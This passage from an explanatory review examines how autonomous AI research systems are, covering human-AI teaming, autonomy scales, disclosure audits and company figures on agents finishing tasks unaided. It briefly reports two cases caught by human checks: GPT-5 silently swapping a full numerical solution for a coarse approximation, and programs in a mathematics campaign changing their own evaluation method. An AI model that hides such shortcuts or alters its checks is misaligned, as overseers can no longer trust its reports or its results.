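The results suggest that stored taste changed where the system searched but did not improve the trained controllers. But a different researcher operated each version, so the differences may come from the operators. The shared scaffold also contained much of the same taste, since it required agents to explain why each result occurred, so the experiment can't show what kkanbu would add to a loop without those rules.

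A stored profile also can't do everything the person it represents can. Kkanbu doesn't check whether agents followed its earlier advice or whether it has given two lines of research contradictory guidance. The system flagged nine answers as low in confidence, and kkanbu gave five of them anyway, with a warning.

### Is human involvement a defect?

Developers who want to automate research have good reasons to treat human involvement as a defect, since it slows the work and makes it hard to tell what the system can do on its own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that spent several weeks improving the later stages of a language model's training without human involvement. It came close to the top human entry on a public leaderboard. But the leaderboard supplied the measure of success, so the system didn't have to work out what counted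 as a good result.

Emami and colleagues take the opposite view, that researchers should study the person and the agent as a single system. They describe its value as

U = CA − CD,

where CA is how much better the team performs than its best member would alone, and CD is the cost of working together. Suppose an agent's work alone is worth 60 points, a person's 50 and their joint work 66. The advantage is 6. If explaining and checking cost the equivalent of 8 points, U is −2 and the agent should work alone. Emami and colleagues expect people to add most to long, open-ended projects whose results take expert judgement, and least where software can verify the answer.

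They support this view with cases in which experts caught serious errors. A complexity theorist writing up a theorem with Gemini 3 Pro corrected a false assumption in one of the lemmas. A physicist working with GPT-5 on a model of nuclear fusion noticed that it had replaced a full numerical solution with a coarse approximation without indicating the change. In Lange and colleagues' mathematics campaign, a manual check also found the programs that had changed the evaluation method.

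These cases show that people can catch errors that agents miss, but they don't show how much a typical project gains. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that teams of people and AI rarely outperform the better of the two working alone, and that fair comparisons are expensive. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a person can step in at any stage. A model that judged the system's papers found strong ones both with and without human refinement. None of these studies compares the same system on the same tasks with and without a working scientist.

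The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on that benefit. Lange and colleagues state that the ALIFE paper's human authors remain responsible for its methods and claims. Fujimura's five papers list "Autonomous Research Agents" as their author, and an agent can't answer for a mistake or be made to correct it years later. Fujimura could, as the person who released the papers, but he didn't choose their questions or check the work as an author would.

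Putting a person's name on the work is also a weak safeguard if that person sees only the final report. A single Kosmos run executes far more code than anyone could check while reading its conclusions. Emami and colleagues therefore consider a final review inadequate and want people to inspect logs and code during the work. The objection is that these inspections take up much of the time automation was meant to save.

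Lange and colleagues suggest using autonomous runs to screen many directions cheaply and having people develop and verify the most promising ones. This puts human effort where it is likely to matter most. It also means that people always select among runs, so readers would need to know how many runs people looked at before choosing one.

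## Measuring autonomy: levels, disclosure audits and task success

Readers can test a claim that a system is autonomous by rating the system on a scale of autonomy, checking what its developers disclosed, or counting how often it finishes tasks without help. These methods can give different results. CAMEO, the materials system, reached a high level on one scale even though people took part in every cycle and its developers released no code.

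### Levels of autonomy

Ding and colleagues ask five questions about each system, which they call axes:

- **Initiative.** Who selects the problem or the next action?
- **Judgement.** Who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported?
- **Execution.** Does the system run tools and experiments without approval for each step?
- **Iteration.** Does it revise its hypotheses in response to results?
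- **Accountability.** Do the developers disclose traces, random seeds, prompts and human interventions?

These axes lead to six levels. All the systems in the survey's sample fall between L2 and L4:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Assists a person | None |
| L1 | Searches and writes code while a person directs the work | None |
| L2 | Completes one stage on its own | Proactive Reviewer, a reviewing agent |
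| L3 | Links several stages, from an idea to a report | ChatBattery |
| L4 | Uses its results to decide the next step | The AI Scientist, CAMEO |
| L5 | Does open-ended research | None |

Ding and colleagues also divide L4 into mechanical and validated loops.

The scale mixes two properties. The step from L2 to L3 depends on how many stages a system covers, while L4 depends on feedback. The digit-recognition agent only runs experiments, which fits L2, but each result determines its next change, which fits L4. Ding and colleagues record the highest level a system reaches, so this agent would rank above a pipeline that takes an idea to a manuscript without feeding results back.

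The level also doesn't show how much people did. CAMEO ranks two levels above Proactive Reviewer, which needs nobody once it has started.

King sorts systems by the kind of science they do, using four overlapping classes. A scientific assistant supports research under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out computational research in several steps. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. An AI Scientist forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment or computation, and repeatedly revises them, "with a specified degree of autonomy". Because that degree can vary, even King's highest class doesn't determine how autonomous a system is.

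The two schemes differ on Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist, mainly in how much credit they give it for having a loop of any kind. Ding and colleagues place it at L4, the highest level that any system in their sample reached. King discusses it among the agentic scientific systems, despite its name, and warns that a language model that writes a paper is not necessarily an AI Scientist. Ding and colleagues also call the system's loop mechanical because its own scores drive it, so both schemes leave open whether it revises hypotheses as a scientist would.

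### Rating tasks instead of systems

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. It assigns levels to individual tasks, which avoids giving one label to a system that does some tasks alone and others only with help.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned levels from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is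 involved. The levels between them progress from assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. The share reported as autonomous could therefore be more than 90, about 26 or 0 percent, depending on which level is used as the threshold. Claude also took part in rating the work, which is a weakness because a model may misjudge how much a person contributed, particularly if the person made the important choice in an unrecorded conversation.

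### What a disagreement between coders means

One person coded all of Ding and colleagues' systems from the full papers. To check these labels, a second coder labelled ten randomly chosen systems without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on the autonomy level for five of the ten. They agreed 60 percent of the time on each of two other questions, how a system checks novelty and whether the developers disclosed how they selected results.

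Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If two coders picked among L2, L3 and L4 at random and equally often, they would agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders probably didn't use the three levels equally often, so the kappa of 0.25 is only a rough estimate. With only ten systems, the rate of agreement across all such systems could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent.

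The second coder read only abstracts, which makes the result harder to interpret. An abstract may describe a system as a "closed loop" without explaining what drives it, and the methods section may show only a simple chain of stages. The coders would then disagree because one of them lacked information, even if the definitions were clear. It is odd that the two agreed 90 percent of the time about which files the developers had released, since Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention such files.

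The low agreement therefore doesn't show that the original labels are wrong, but there is also little evidence that they are right, because no second person has read the full papers. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse groupings, which seems sensible. A label such as "L4" is weak evidence about any one system, and the answers to the five questions behind it are more useful. Two readers can disagree about whether a system is at L3 or L4 while agreeing that people chose its topic and that a score guided its experiments.

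### What 24 systems disclosed

A disclosure audit avoids some of this uncertainty by asking what an outsider could inspect. Ding and colleagues searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026 and found 125 candidates after removing duplicates. They judged 35 of these to be relevant and coded 26 in full, of which 24 were working systems and two were a study and a position paper. For each one they recorded:

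- the stages it covers
- its autonomy level
- how people or software evaluated its output
- which files the developers released
- where people entered the process
- how the system or its developers checked novelty
- whether the developers disclosed how many attempts they made and how they chose among them.

If they couldn't find an answer, they marked the entry "not disclosed" and didn't guess. These are the main results for the 24 working systems:

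| Disclosure | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human entry point | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How results were selected | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or traces | 9 | 38% |

At least 11 systems came with code but no seeds or traces. With the code alone, an outsider can start a new run but can't see what happened in the original. For the digit-recognition project, the code would show how the agent trains a network. A trace would also show that the agent tried forty learning rates and that a person told it on the second day to stop using large rotations.

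The gap remains without the five chemistry, materials and similar systems that Ding and colleagues included for comparison, as only 8 of the other 19 systems (42 percent) released seeds or traces. The researchers didn't test whether the released code runs, so an outsider could rerun at most 83 percent of all 24 systems from their code.

The figure for human entry points covers the 21 systems in which people had some disclosed role. According to Ding and colleagues, the other three run to completion once someone has started them. The figure counts a system whose user only names a topic the same as one whose user approves every step. It is also unclear whether a higher figure would be better, since it could come from more honest reporting or from less autonomous systems.

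### Turning the audit into a checklist

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for people who review papers about research agents. It links each disclosure to the failure it helps to expose and to the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. An invented version for the digit-recognition project shows how this could work:

| Disclosure | Failure it could expose | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
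| Seeds and traces | Nobody can reproduce the result | The seed, command and full log for every run |
| Selection | The paper presents the best of forty runs as typical | The number of runs and the rule for choosing one |
| Novelty check | The method already exists under another name | The searches and the closest papers they found |
| Human entry points | The paper credits the agent with a person's idea | A dated list of what each person did |

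Requiring minimum evidence matters because a yes-or-no question is easy to satisfy. "We selected the best run" discloses a selection policy, but not whether there were two runs or two thousand. The developers of The AI Scientist disclosed much more about their workshop test by publishing the counts at each stage.

A reviewer can't tell from the checklist whether the list of human actions is complete. A trace records messages that pass through the scaffold. If someone discards a project after a conversation in a corridor, the trace won't include that conversation, so the developers have to report such decisions themselves.

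### Success without help

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents finish in-house researchers' tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of two reports with this title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

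OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, has newer figures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the rate roughly doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Even in October, agents failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in both groups.

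How often agents succeed without help varies widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they did so 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers to users).

An overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would complete about 36 percent of them alone. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring and it grew to three fifths of the tasks, the same agents would complete 57 percent alone. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so stronger models and better delegation could both explain the rise.

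According to the September report, OpenAI at that time used an agent to classify each task's outcome and set the time bands from estimates of how long a person would take. The company left out tasks when it couldn't find evidence of the true outcome, which could greatly affect the success rate. If 32 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 38 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 32 of 70, or 46 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 32 to 62 percent.

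An agent's success rate with human help is a separate measure from its success rate without help. OpenAI found that over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 40, 22 of them after a person stepped in, the success rate is 40 percent overall but 18 percent without help. A count of interventions also doesn't distinguish between supplying a missing password and pointing out that the whole approach was wrong.

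These figures cover only what happens after a researcher has chosen a task and decided to give it to an agent. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

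### Why 46 and 88 percent can't be compared

Google DeepMind published a figure that seems to conflict with OpenAI's. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It is tempting to subtract this from 100 and conclude that Google DeepMind's agents work alone 12 percent of the time and OpenAI's 46 percent. But the companies counted different things:

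| Company | What it counted | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Agents completed 46% without intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes | A person steered or contributed to about 88% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work, weighted by human working time | Claude led 26% under human supervision |

A single laboratory could report both that agents finished 46 percent of tasks alone and that people had a part in 88 percent of code changes. For example, if its researchers delegated 50 tasks, agents might finish the 23 easy ones alone, with one code change each. The other 27, which are harder, might need human help and six changes each, or 162 changes in total. People would then have had a part in 162 of the 185 changes.

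The figures also cover different cases. OpenAI's figure covers only work that researchers chose to give to agents, and failed attempts lower it. A count of code changes may include work that people never meant to delegate, and it probably leaves out attempts that ended with no change. "Steer" is also a broad term. If a person describes a task in detail and then leaves the agent alone, one company might count that as steering and the other as a task completed without help.

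Measuring autonomy by time would produce yet another result. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. If each researcher also worked eight hours, agents accounted for 85 percent of the total hours. That share includes unproductive time, such as when an agent repeats a failed experiment all night.

Faster research isn't evidence of autonomy either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR had access to the company's internal data. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI probably explained most of the speed-up. According to a summary by Globaia, AI contributed mainly by helping researchers and could not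 yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training a model. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

The same distinction helps interpret two statements from Google DeepMind. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements are hard to reconcile on speed but compatible on autonomy, because the article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems assisting scientists who build the next models.

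### A record of interventions

A record of each intervention preserves information that a percentage loses. Consider an invented project in which an agent tries to improve digit recognition and writes a paper about the result. The project's log contains 200 steps, where a step is any recorded action by the agent or a person. People took ten of them:

| Stage | What the person did | Time | Would the result have changed without it? |
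|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an idea | Asked whether accuracy could improve without collecting new images | 20 min | Yes, the agent would have studied another question |
| Designing experiments | Wrote the evaluator | 3 h | Yes, the search would have pursued a different score |
| Designing experiments | Approved the agent's plan unchanged | 10 min | No |
| Running experiments | Renewed an expired access key | 5 min | Yes, the project would have stopped |
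| Running experiments | Limited rotations to 10 degrees after seeing upside-down 6s labelled as 6s | 15 min | Yes, rotation would have lowered accuracy |
| Running experiments | Restarted a crashed program | 5 min | No, the scaffold would have restarted it an hour later |
| Analysing results | Asked for a comparison with longer training alone | 10 min | Yes, the paper would have credited rotation with too much of the gain |
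| Writing up | Corrected spelling and figure labels | 30 min | No |
| Reviewing | Checked every reference and found no errors | 1 h 30 min | No |
| Publishing | Chose this manuscript from four | 40 min | Yes, a different paper would have appeared |

The agent took 190 of the 200 steps, so its developers could call the project 95 percent autonomous:

190 / 200 = 95%.

To measure autonomy by decisions, someone has to list the choices that shaped the paper's question, method, evidence or conclusion. In this project there were eight. People made five of them: they chose the question, the evaluator, the limit on rotation, the extra comparison and the manuscript. The agent made three, which were to try rotated images, to keep the original network and to run each version from five random starts. By this measure, the project was 38 percent autonomous:

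3 / 8 = 38%.

The difference arises because most steps involve no important choice. The agent opened files, started programs and read logs, and it could have done many of these things in another order without affecting the paper. Measured by time, the agent's share is different again, at 86 percent, because it ran for 40 hours while people spent 6 hours and 45 minutes on the project.

The percentage based on steps is also easy to inflate. If the scaffold started to log every file the agent opens, the same project might have 2,000 steps. With the same ten human steps, it would score as 99.5 percent autonomous, although nobody had worked differently. A count of decisions is harder to inflate in this way but depends more on judgement. Another person might leave out the choice of network, or count the conclusion as a ninth decision. Publishing the record lets readers make their own count.

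The time a person spends on a task is a poor guide to its importance. Limiting the rotations took 15 minutes and reversed the result, while checking the references took 90 minutes and changed nothing. The reference check was still worthwhile, because nobody knew beforehand that all the references were correct. Renewing the access key took no scientific judgement, but the project couldn't continue without it. A useful record therefore needs to include both what the person did and whether it mattered.

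The answers in the last column are estimates, and the people who give them may overrate their own contribution or, if they are promoting the system, underrate it. Researchers can test some of these estimates. For example, they could restart the agent a few times from the files it had just before the person limited the rotations, withhold the instruction, and see how often it finds the problem itself. Testing the choice of question would be much harder, because without it the agent would have carried out a different project.
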